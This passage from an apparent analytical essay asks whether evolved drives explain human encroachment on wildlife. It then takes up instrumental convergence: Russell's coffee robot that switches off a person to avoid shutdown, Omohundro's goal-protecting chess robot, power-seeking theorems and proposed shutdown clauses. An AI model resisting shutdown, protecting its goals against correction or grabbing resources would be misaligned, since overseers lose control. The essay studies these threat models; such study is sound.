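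Few kill sites would survive in any case, and people wouldn't have had to hunt very intensively. Large animals breed slowly, so a small increase in deaths each year can eventually wipe them out. In 2001 John Alroy simulated the arrival of hunters in North America, assuming that their numbers grew slowly and that they killed whatever prey they met. The simulation included no change in climate, yet it correctly predicted the fate of 32 out of 41 species. This shows that hunters could have caused the extinctions without singling out the largest animals, though it doesn't prove that they did.

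The cause of extinction is much clearer in New Zealand. Polynesians settled there around 1300, and within about 150 years all nine species of moa, large flightless birds, were extinct. The climate was fairly stable, and the human population was probably no more than a few thousand. The settlers hunted moa for food and ate their eggs.

Humans were probably the main cause of the extinctions worldwide, though climate change probably made some species easier to wipe out, particularly in the north. If so, people can displace other species without markets, industry or large populations. Encroachment began before modern economies, which have changed its scale and many of its methods.

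### How much of the harm do people intend?

Most of the harm to other species today appears to be a by-product of things people do for other reasons. No one has a reliable global percentage, partly because harm can be intended in different ways. A farmer who poisons wolves wants there to be fewer wolves. A fishing crew kills fish on purpose but would like just as many to be there next year. A company that drains a marsh to build houses may not know what lives there.

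Of the five drivers ranked by Jaureguiberry and colleagues, only direct exploitation consists mainly of deliberately taking wild animals and plants. Some of its harm is still accidental, as when nets catch turtles. Farmland, pollution and climate change harm wildlife even when nobody intends it, and people have spread many invasive species, such as ship rats, by accident. But exploitation ranks about level with changes in land and sea use, so deliberate killing and harvesting account for a large part of the total harm.

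The Red List assessment of the western gorilla allows a more detailed comparison. IUCN's impact scores combine whether a threat is still present, how much of the population it affects and how fast it reduces numbers. The highest possible score is 9. Maisels and colleagues gave these scores:

| Threat to western gorillas | Impact score | Are gorillas the target? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting and trapping aimed at other species | 8 | No |
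| Hunting aimed at gorillas for use | 7 | Yes |
| Persecution or control | 7 | Yes |
| Industrial farming | 7 | No |
| Viral disease | 7 | No |
| Climate change | 7 | No |
| Large-scale logging | 6 | No |
| Small farms, mining, roads | 5 each | No |

Hunting aimed at other species gets the highest score because it affects most western gorillas, while hunting aimed at gorillas affects a minority. A wire snare can injure or kill a gorilla even if the hunter set it for an antelope. These are coarse expert scores, though, and the line between the two kinds of hunting is not always clear. For example, a hunter looking for antelope may come across a gorilla and deliberately shoot it.

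Campaigns to wipe out a species are much rarer than hunting for food or clearing land. One of the best-known targets was the thylacine, a striped, dog-like marsupial that is now extinct. Tasmania's government paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines between 1888 and 1909 because farmers blamed them for killing sheep.

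## Are the motives behind encroachment evolved drives or means to other ends?

The Tasmanian farmers who wanted thylacines dead wanted to protect their sheep, and they kept sheep mainly for money. Most encroachment has a similar chain of reasons behind it. Premise 1 of the evolved-drives argument is that humans displace other species because they have drives to reproduce, dominate and acquire. To test it, we need to know which things in the chain people want for their own sake, and whether those wants come from natural selection.

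One way to tell whether someone wants a thing as a final goal or only as a means (an instrumental goal) is to ask whether they would still want it if they could have everything it brings without it. If they would, it is at least partly a final goal.

### From forest to field to money

Clearing forest to grow crops such as soybeans is a common form of encroachment. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024) links the expansion of farmland to international demand for timber, soy, palm oil and beef. A farmer who clears forest would almost certainly be just as happy with a field that someone else had cleared years ago, if it cost the same, because felling and burning trees is hard work that few people do for fun. In some other kinds of encroachment, the act itself is part of what people want. A trophy hunter who pays to shoot a buffalo would not be satisfied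 with simply being given the horns.

Growing soybeans is also a means to an end, since most commercial farmers would switch to maize if it paid better. A family that eats what it grows has fewer intermediate goals, because it gets food directly from the field without needing to earn money first.

The money from encroachment buys food, comfort, security and standing. Hunger and the dislike of cold are among the clearest evolved drives, and a hungry person wants to eat for its own sake. Security is more mixed, because fear is evolved but buying crop insurance is a reasoned way to have less to fear.

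Most of the world's soy feeds farm animals, so the final consumer may be someone who likes chicken, lives far from the forest and has never thought about what the chicken ate. UNEP estimates that consumption in the European Union, the United States and China causes about twice as much land-related biodiversity loss as occurs within their borders. An evolved liking for meat helps pay for clearing the forest, but nobody between the farmer and the diner has to want less forest.

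### Is there a drive to acquire?

Some animals have a drive to acquire things. The biologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels in bare cages on liquid food, so they had never dug a hole or handled a nut. When he later gave them nuts, they tried to bury them in the solid floor. They had never lived through a winter, so they could not have been planning for one. Farmers, by contrast, usually fill their barns because they expect to need the food in winter.

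Some people behave similarly to the squirrels. Around 2.5% of adults have hoarding disorder, which makes it distressing to part with even useless possessions. Twin studies suggest that genes account for about half of the variation in hoarding. So people can acquire and keep things for no further purpose, though this doesn't show that selection favoured the habit. Hoarders mostly fill their homes with old newspapers and clothes, which takes very little from other species.

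If people had a general drive to acquire, we might expect nearly everyone to want as much money as possible. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. Between 8% and 39%, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. This minority tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power and success.

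The survey was about imagined lives, and people who received $10 million might then want more. A limited want can also be large. Giving everyone alive just $1 million would take more than ten times the world's current household wealth.

The economist Richard Easterlin used a long-running American survey to argue that people's wants rise as fast as their incomes. Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, analysed the full data from 11,865 people and found that those with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants. The survey listed only ten goods, such as a second car and a holiday home, so some rich people may simply have had everything on the list.

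Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that only about half of the respondents in the same survey wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average, and that the share who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Genes don't change that fast, so the desire for wealth must depend a good deal on culture and circumstances. Bain suspects that Americans wanted more money because they had to rely more on themselves as public services shrank. If so, much of the extra desire was instrumental.

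### Is status a final goal?

Status is a better candidate than money for an evolved final goal. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research on status, which they define as respect, admiration and voluntary deference from others. This excludes rank gained by frightening people. To count as fundamental, a motive has to affect long-term well-being, prompt many kinds of behaviour and appear across cultures and personalities. It must also be more than a by-product of some other motive, which is the condition that matters most here.

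The evidence mostly suggests that people seek status for reasons beyond wanting others to like and accept them, though some psychologists think that is the only reason. People with higher status were happier even after researchers allowed for how accepted they felt. When business students graduated and took jobs, their happiness rose or fell with their status among their new colleagues. In a study of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, those who felt respected were happier in every region.

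These findings are weaker evidence about where the motive came from. Status brings many things besides acceptance, including influence over decisions and better access to scarce resources. Anderson and colleagues point out that these rewards would give people a strong reason to pursue status even without an evolved desire for it. A child who sees that respected people usually get their way might come to enjoy respect for its own sake. But high status helps many social animals reproduce, so it would be surprising if humans had not evolved to care about it.

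Unlike with food, people also want more status than others have. *Striving for superiority* describes an experiment with 226 participants in which people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone's status was equal. Extra farmland can't satisfy this desire for everyone, as it can hunger, because not everyone can be above average. People who compete for status through what they own may therefore keep buying more for as long as their neighbours do.

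How much land people use in seeking status depends on what others admire. Anderson and colleagues note that good hunters have high status in many small-scale societies, while a design firm may value creativity. In one university research group, status depended mainly on technical skill and had nothing to do with income. Progress Educational Trust reports that the anthropologist Paul Hooper observed Tsimane families in lowland Bolivia who moved closer to market towns and began to buy things like expensive wristwatches and nylon school backpacks. He thought these were largely status symbols. Such goods take little land compared with a herd of cattle.

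### Why a motive can be both evolved and instrumental

"Evolved" describes a motive's origin and "instrumental" describes its role in someone's plans, so a single act can involve both. According to Heylighen, who defends the drive reading, people imagine possible futures, find some attractive and others repellent because of evolved feelings, then choose an attractive one as a goal and plan how to reach it. The soy farmer might picture the neighbours admiring a new house, then check the price of soybeans and plan to clear the forest at the edge of the farm to pay for it. Selection may have produced the pleasure in being admired, but it can't have produced a drive to grow soy, because Brazil had hardly any commercial soy farms before the 1960s.

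An instrumental goal usually changes when a better means comes along. Americans mostly stopped lighting their lamps with whale oil when kerosene became cheap in the 1860s. But manufacturers later learned to make margarine from whale oil, and twentieth-century whalers killed nearly three million whales. People had no lasting desire to kill or spare whales. The number they killed depended largely on what they could use whales for and how easily they could catch them.

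Premise 1 could mean that evolved drives supply most of the final goals for which people encroach on other species, which seems right. It could also mean that people have a drive to take land or push other species aside, but there is very little evidence for that. The important question is therefore how far encroachment depends on the particular goals that evolution supplied. Humans differ enough in their goals, and in how they organise themselves, to give us some evidence on this.

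### Fewer children, but not less consumption

People have had fewer children as they have grown richer, which is not what we would expect if they expanded because they wanted as many descendants as possible. According to Our World in Data, the global fertility rate has more than halved since the 1960s. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts it at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the rate has probably already fallen below the roughly 2.2 births needed to keep the world's population steady.

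The old link between wealth and family size has also weakened or reversed. Rich and high-status people typically had more children than poorer people before birth rates fell and fewer afterwards, according to *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality*.

Small families might still make evolutionary sense if they produced richer children who went on to have more children of their own. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested this by following 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants, until 2009. People from small families got better school marks, were more likely to go to university and earned more, and some of the advantage passed to their children and grandchildren. But they did not have more descendants, and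 the surest way to have many was still to have many children.

This fits the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's theory that selection gave people a desire for wealth and status because these used to lead to more surviving children. In his account, the desire remains in a modern economy, but satisfying it often means having fewer children and spending more on each. *Status Competition, Inequality, and Fertility* (Shenk, Kaplan and Hooper, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which stronger competition for status has this effect, especially when inequality is high. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* illustrates the trade-off by contrasting parenthood, which most people can achieve, with the job of chief executive, which only one person in a company can hold.

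Status competition is only one possible cause of falling birth rates. The model can show that it would lower them, but not how much of the actual fall it explains. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that none of the usual explanations they examined, including income, housing costs and women's education, accounts for the pattern. They guess that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

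Resource use kept rising as births fell. UNEP reports that population growth slowed from 1.9% a year in the 1970s to about 0.8% in the early 2020s, while the extraction of materials such as crops, timber, fuel, metals and gravel rose from 8.4 tonnes per person in 1970 to 12.2 tonnes in 2020. Since 2000, rising incomes have contributed about one and a half times as much as population growth to the increase in total extraction.

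Land use followed a different pattern, and it matters more to most wildlife than gravel does. As yields rose, the area of intensively used land per person almost halved, from 1.2 hectares in 1970 to 0.63 in 2022, but the total area still grew by about 12%. So people with fewer children did not necessarily need more land each, but they did not leave the land they saved to other species, because the population grew and became richer.

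The fall in births is strong evidence that encroachment doesn't depend on a desire for many children, but weaker evidence against the broader view that its motives are evolved drives. If Kaplan is right, people with small families are still pursuing evolved goals when they buy a bigger car. A defender of premise 1 can drop the drive to reproduce from the explanation and keep the drives for status and comfort.

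### Companies have no instincts

Companies did not evolve and do not feel hunger, yet they log the forests where gorillas live and clear others to plant soy. This seems to be a problem for LeCun's claim in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". LeCun also pointed to orangutans' lack of interest in dominance. But an orangutan would gain little from more territory than it can use, whereas a company can sell whatever it grows on the extra land.

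In the same exchange, LeCun and Russell treated companies as agents with objectives. Russell described a large corporation as a system for maximizing profit, which makes it hard to switch off the harmful things it does. LeCun called corporations and governments super-human entities and said that we use laws to correct their aims, though he admitted that this occasionally fails.

One objection is that companies consist of people, whose evolved drives sometimes clearly affect what the company does. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers often expand a company beyond the size that is best for its shareholders, because running a bigger company brings them more power and pay. Being a company is also evidently not enough to make an organisation expand. Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley reported in 2011 that most small-business owners in the United States had little desire to grow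 their business, and that many had started it for reasons such as being their own boss.

The people in a large company may want nothing that resembles expansion. A teacher's pension fund may own shares in a company that clears forest. The teacher wants a secure retirement, the fund manager wants a bonus and the bulldozer driver wants to pay the rent. The company could replace all its staff over 20 years and probably keep clearing land at much the same rate, as long as that remained profitable. Competition may also leave it little choice, since a company that makes no money will eventually close or get bought.

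Companies are therefore good evidence that an organisation can encroach on other species without anyone in it having a drive to do so. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen without any evolved drives, because their workers, owners and customers all have them. For example, growing soy for chicken feed would earn little profit if customers didn't like chicken.

### Monks with modest wants

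Monks have the same abilities as anyone else but give up private property, children and most luxuries. If personal appetites were the main cause of encroachment, we might expect monks to take very little land. Some did, but others took a great deal.

The Cistercians, an order founded in France in 1098, set out to live simply and by their own labour. They wore undyed wool and ate no meat unless they were ill. By the thirteenth century their abbeys were among the largest wool producers in England, and Fountains Abbey in Yorkshire kept many thousands of sheep. The monks cleared woods, drained marshes and in some places moved villagers off the land to make room for farms. Nobles who wanted the monks' prayers gave them much of their land, but the monks also bought and exchanged land to enlarge their estates. Income from the estates paid for churches, hospitality and alms.

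The Carthusians, whose way of life was if anything stricter, instead limited their growth. Their early twelfth-century rules restricted a house to about 13 monks and 16 lay brothers, who did most of the manual work, and forbade it to own land outside fixed boundaries. This was partly practical, since the first house stood high in the Alps and its monks did not want to have to beg or travel to support a larger community.

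Both orders asked their members to want little for themselves, so personal appetite does not explain the difference between them well. The Cistercians had a shared purpose that more land could always serve, and no effective limit on how much they held. This supports the instrumental reading, though not conclusively. A vow of poverty doesn't remove the evolved desire for respect, so abbots could still take pride in a splendid church, and rival abbeys could compete for prestige much as rival families do.

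The Carthusians could have used more land too, and they were capable of managing it, but they had decided how much they needed.

### Conservation agencies want land too

Conservation organisations seek land and money to protect other species, not out of an instinct for territory. An organisation that wants to protect elephants needs somewhere for them to live and guards to keep poachers out. African Parks, for example, manages more than 20 protected areas on behalf of African governments, raises money from donors and aims to be managing 30 by 2030.

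This is about as clear a case as one could find of people acquiring land as a means to another end. It also shows that acquiring land is not the same as encroachment. A soy company and a conservation agency may bid for the same forest, and its wildlife will do much better if the agency wins. An observer who knew only that both wanted the land could predict that they would compete, but not how the wildlife would fare.

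The agency's aims may still leave someone out. When Uganda made the Bwindi forest a national park in 1991, partly to protect mountain gorillas, the government evicted the Batwa, who had long hunted and gathered there. Many became landless labourers or squatters on other people's farms. The officials wanted the forest for the gorillas and had the power to clear it of people, so they did not need to dislike the Batwa to evict them.

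Conservation agency staff are products of evolution like anyone else, and some no doubt enjoy the status of saving a famous animal. Their concern for elephants may have grown out of an evolved tendency to care for the young and helpless. But selection could hardly have favoured protecting elephants in particular, since they eat crops and sometimes kill people. Evolved minds can evidently adopt goals very different from anything that helped their ancestors, and land can be useful for those goals too.

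### Every human in the evidence evolved

The best argument that evolved drives are behind encroachment is that the reasons for clearing a field nearly always trace back to something like hunger, comfort, care for children or the wish for respect. Without such wants, nobody would pay for the soybeans grown there. The desire for status also helps to explain why people who already have plenty continue to consume more.

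The best argument that people seek land as a means to other ends is that they want it for so many different purposes. They have taken it to feed their families, pay shareholders, build abbeys and protect gorillas, and they often switch to a cheaper means when one appears. If they had a drive for land itself, they would respond less to prices. On this view, so many people want land because it is useful for getting other things, and evolution explains only why they have wants at all.

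We can't tell from the evidence which of the two readings is right, because it includes no being with human abilities and entirely different final goals. The people in these cases differ in how many children they have, how they organise themselves and what they say they are working for, but they all evolved. We can compare them with one another, but we have to guess how a being without evolved drives would act.

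Human goals may also be less varied than they look. A Cistercian abbot and a soy trader would have disagreed about almost everything important, but both felt hunger, feared death and probably liked praise. These shared feelings could partly explain why either man wanted more land. Comparing humans with other animals doesn't rule this out, because other animals evolved too.

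## Would a capable agent without evolved drives still acquire resources?

No known being has human abilities without an evolutionary history, but theorists can reason about one. They describe an agent only by its goals and options, leaving out hunger, fear and pride, and work out what it would have reason to do. Most find some reason for such an agent to improve its position, but they disagree about how often that means acquiring resources.

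### From a chess robot to a general thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was one of the first to make the argument in detail. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives". By this he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and these do not depend on ancestry.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play without power, so it would try to stop people from unplugging it. Better software would improve all its later games, so it would try to improve itself. It would also protect its goal. An agent that loves books, for example, has a reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it to burn them, because its future actions would then work against what it wants now. Finally, almost any goal is easier to reach with more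 space, time, matter and usable energy. Omohundro concludes that a carelessly designed chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

The word "sociopath" depends on Omohundro's further assumption that such a system would not, by default, care whom it hurt in getting resources. Matter is useful, so the robot has a reason to take it, but the robot ignores the owner only if nothing else in its goals counts against theft.

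The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which begins by agreeing with much of what Pinker, Zador and LeCun say. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring because it evolved, but an AI need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

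In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that some means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one of these means, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on survival for its own sake. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a program that can make exact copies of itself and so may have little reason to preserve any one copy.

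Bostrom thinks "drive" is a misleading word for an AI's tendency to acquire resources. Most people fill in tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it. If Bostrom is right, an AI would similarly seek resources because they help it achieve other goals.

Carlsmith's reply to the evolved-drives argument also starts from the usefulness of power. In a passage quoted in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Carlsmith writes that power is "extremely useful to accomplishing objectives", and that this is true "almost by definition". Critics often treat the warning about AI as a generalisation from human power-seeking, but Carlsmith's inference would be the same if humans did not seek power.

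Because the reply doesn't start from human behaviour, that behaviour provides little support for it. The reply has to depend on what we can prove about agents in general, or on what researchers observe in actual AI systems.

### The coffee robot

Russell illustrated the argument with a simple case in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can prevent this by pressing a button that switches off the person. Russell says that the robot will press the button however small the chance of being switched off, with "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

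Russell gave no figures, but it is easy to check the claim with made-up ones. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 and that the chance of a switch-off is 1%. The robot then compares:

$$\text{press: } 1 \qquad\qquad \text{don't press: } 0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 0.99$$

It presses for the sake of an extra hundredth of a cup.

LeCun answered that nobody sensible would build such a machine without "safeguard terms in the objective". We can add one to the sum as a penalty, *h*, that the robot pays if it presses the button. Pressing is now worth 1 − *h*, so the robot presses only if

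$$1 - h > 0.99, \quad \text{that is, if } h < 0.01.$$

A penalty of 0.02 is therefore enough to make the robot leave the button alone. If the chance of a switch-off were 20%, the penalty would have to be at least 0.2. In this model, the instrumental motive is exactly as strong as the robot's expected loss from being switched off, whether or not LeCun is right that instrumental goals are generally weak.

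LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, which is right if its job is to deliver a single cup. Suppose instead that its job is to bring one cup a day for a year, and that each day there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good before it does so. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect to deliver about 96 cups. If it presses the button on the first morning, it will deliver 365. To deter the robot, the penalty for pressing the button now has to be worth about 269 cups, so a designer who had tested a penalty of 0.02 on the one-cup robot would have learned very little about the robot with the year-long job.

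Zador instead objected that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button carried a 5% chance that someone would destroy the robot before it delivered the coffee, pressing would be worth 0.95 and the robot would do better by not pressing it. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the first answer one would expect. He added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. This did not reassure Russell, who wants to avoid building robots that nobody can switch off.

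Russell has shown that a machine can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, which refutes the claim that only evolution could supply such a reason. His robot has a very bare objective and a button it can press without penalty, and he has not shown that real machines will have either. LeCun has shown that adding one term to the objective removes the behaviour, so it isn't inevitable. This depends on designers thinking of all the terms they need and making each one large enough, which he has not shown they will do.

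LeCun and Russell both cited Facebook's maximising of clicks to support their case. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing this some years earlier, which to him showed that people can correct a bad objective. To Russell, the example showed that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Each has a point, but Facebook's software did nothing to prevent the correction. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right that a capable agent has reason to protect its goals, such an agent could be harder to correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that the two sides also wanted different levels of certainty, since LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not.

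### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove what most agents would do, which we can't infer from a single robot with a single goal.

The analysis used a standard model called a Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

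In a simplified example, an agent stands in a hallway with two doors. One leads to a state where the agent is permanently off. The other leads to three connected rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them for as long as it likes. The agent is very patient, so all that matters is where it ends up. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the off state and the three rooms, one to each, and the off state gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, the agent does best by going through the second door. With 999 rooms, switching itself off would be best in only one case in a thousand.

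The proof depends on swapping rewards. If a set of rewards makes the off state best, exchanging the off state's reward with that of one of the rooms makes that room best instead. Every set of rewards that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with one that favours staying on, and some that favour staying on are left over. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an option when, for any set of rewards one starts with, at least as many reshufflings favour that option as favour the alternative.

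They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it as follows:

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *s* is the agent's current state, *R* is a reward function drawn at random, and *V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot control where it already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one random reward. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random rewards.

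Gaining power in this sense isn't always the best move. Turner and colleagues give an example in which moving to a state with a power of 3/4 is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. For the rest, the agent does better going straight to a state with a power of 2/3, because the more powerful state is a detour.

The result does apply to some familiar settings, such as the video game Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single game-over screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though hardly any of them have much to do with the game's usual score.

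The theorem covers agents that follow an optimal policy in a finite world that they can fully observe. The world must also have symmetries such that one set of options contains a copy of the other. The count weights every reshuffling of the rewards equally, but developers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that designers usually try to specify a good one. The answer can also depend on how the world is divided into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that if the off state were divided into enough harmless states, the same kind of count would favor being off.

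The theorem covers keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Its biggest gap on the question of encroachment is that it doesn't cover taking resources from others. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, and they state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Turner later relaxed the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that are "retargetable", meaning that changing a setting can direct them towards different outcomes. A satnav is retargetable because the same software will plan a route to any address. The extended theory predicts that trained systems would usually seek power to the extent that they optimise the reward used in their training.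 A theorem of this kind can't establish whether they optimise that reward, because that depends on how training shapes them.

### Agents with random desires

Philosophers have since asked what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow first separates two claims that Bostrom conflates: that resources would be valuable to have, and that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow won't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

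Gallow also warns against making the first claim true by definition. If "power" means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, any agent could find a use for it. But that doesn't show that AI would seek power, since any agent could also find a use for free birthday candles, and nobody predicts that AI will stockpile those.

Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a value. No outcome is favoured in advance, and each value is independent of the others. An earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, concludes that if Sia faces a single decision between any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. On these assumptions, she is as likely to seize a power station as to leave it alone.

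When there are more than two options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. She may find an act's one certain outcome wonderful or terrible, while a gamble over many outcomes tends to average out somewhere in the middle and so is less often the best option. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses the three available acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that every act, including the one that gives up the most resources, has at least a 25% chance of being chosen when there are three acts and at least a 12.5% chance when there are four.

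The results change again when one decision leads to others. Suppose Sia can take one of ten prizes, offered one per day, and the game ends when she takes one. She has ten possible plans, and nine of them begin with waiting. If she picks a plan and sticks to it, and each plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance she will turn down the first prize. Gallow finds a general bias towards choices that allow more choices later, though the case is more complicated for agents that reconsider at every step. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's current desires, as Omohundro and Bostrom expected, but no such bias towards survival, technology or resources.

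The coin-toss result is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence than it sounds. Resources are mainly useful for later decisions, so we would not expect them to matter much in a single decision with nothing after it. The difference between having more choices and having more resources matters more. A couple who spend all their savings on a farm gain land but give up many other things they could have done with the money.

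Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds somewhat more support for the idea that such an agent would seek power. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, weighing the value it places on each outcome by how likely that outcome is. Its goals are again random, and it has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more or less likely. If one option gives the agent everything another does plus something extra, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it, and may give something up or take a risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's abilities in this way, but admits that this takes quite a bit of idealisation.

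Real choices are seldom so simple. For example, a diner might have to choose between two restaurants that each serve one of four dishes at random. The first lets the diner rule out one dish, and the second lets the diner make one dish three times as likely as each of the others. Someone who dislikes only liver should choose the first, where a good meal is certain, over the second, where the chance is five in six. But if the diner likes only lasagne, the second is better because it offers a one in two chance of getting it instead of one in three. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will prefer, because which option is better sometimes depends on what they want.

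These differences matter much less for an agent that could bring about almost any outcome it liked, because it could both rule out the outcomes it dislikes and secure the one it wants. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents of this kind, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. If AI agents instead live among many rivals, as people do, seeking power is usually risky and the theory predicts much less about their behavior. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

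Tarsney's and Gallow's models differ partly in whether the agent cares how it gets what it wants. In Tarsney's model, a cup of tea is the same outcome whether or not the agent bought a plantation along the way, so the plantation can only help. Gallow's agent, Sia, treats these as different outcomes and may prefer the tea without the plantation. People who train AI systems generally want them to care about how they do things, which makes Gallow's assumption more realistic. But people also want AI systems that get results, and an agent that cares only slightly about its methods would behave more like Tarsney's.

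### Goals with limits built in

In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry argues that machine goals are narrower than animal drives and that designers can also make them conditional, limited in time and set from outside. Boudry suggests instructing a system to pursue a task only while it is running and "subject at all times to further instructions", perhaps with a clause that cuts the reward to zero if the system resists shutdown.

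Boudry's clause works well on the coffee robot, which now gains nothing by pressing the button and so accepts 0.99. It also works on the robot with the year-long job, which would lose an expected 96 cups by pressing. Under the clause, the loss from pressing grows automatically with the length of the job, whereas LeCun's fixed penalty has to be set higher for longer jobs.

Boudry also points out that no chess engine resists being unplugged when it is about to deliver checkmate. But an engine can only make moves in its game, while Omohundro's chess robot could try to stop someone from unplugging it.

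It is harder to say what counts as resistance. Pressing the button clearly does, but the robot could also make itself less likely to meet anyone who might switch it off by taking the back stairs or delivering the coffee at five in the morning. Omohundro expected this kind of problem. He thought that a system given a revulsion against rewriting its own code might build a second system to do the work instead. That worry is reasonable when a rule forbids something the agent still has reason to do. It is much weaker if the agent wants people to be able to stop it, since it would have no reason to look for a way around the rule.

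Boudry and Omohundro disagree less than they seem to. Omohundro said from the start that the drives he describes appear unless someone counteracts them, and Boudry proposes a way to do that. They disagree about how easy it is. Boudry writes of the goals "we encode", but developers mostly train language models rather than writing goals into them line by line, so they have to do more than word a good goal.

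### When the theory predicts resource-seeking

According to these arguments, an agent will seek resources when its goals are about outcomes in the world, those goals reach far enough into the future, and it can get resources without giving up much. The coffee robot can illustrate each condition if we ignore the off switch and suppose its coffee machine is unreliable.

Suppose a robot makes coffee with a machine that breaks down on 5% of days, and the neighbours have another machine in their kitchen. With both, the robot would never miss a cup. If its goal is for people to have coffee, it has a reason to take the second machine. A robot whose only goal is to follow its instructions correctly may not, because it can follow them just as correctly on days when they produce no coffee. A robot whose goal is for people to have coffee may also leave the second machine alone if it has a strong aversion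 to taking anything from the neighbours.

The length of the job matters because getting resources takes effort now and brings benefits later. Suppose the effort of fetching the second machine is equivalent to losing half a cup of coffee. A robot that has to deliver one cup shouldn't fetch it, because the machine is worth only a twentieth of a cup. If the robot has to deliver a cup a day for a year, the machine is worth about 18 cups, so fetching it is worthwhile.

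The robot must also be able to get at the machine. If the neighbours lock their kitchen, the theory predicts only that the robot has a reason to get the key. The robot must also account for what other people might do. If there is a 10% chance that the neighbours catch it at once and have it scrapped, taking the machine gives an expected 328 cups, compared with about 347 for leaving it alone, so even the robot with the year-long job should stay out of the kitchen. If a shop down the road sells coffee machines and the robot has a budget, it can buy one instead of taking the neighbours' machine.

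## Would such an agent take enough to displace others?

A coffee robot that already has two coffee machines and never fails to make a cup has no reason to take a third. Its goal gives it a reason to want some resources, but not everything. An AI would displace people only if it took a great deal of what they depend on, so we need to know how strong an instrumental motive can get and what might stop it.

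### How hard do agents pursue a means?

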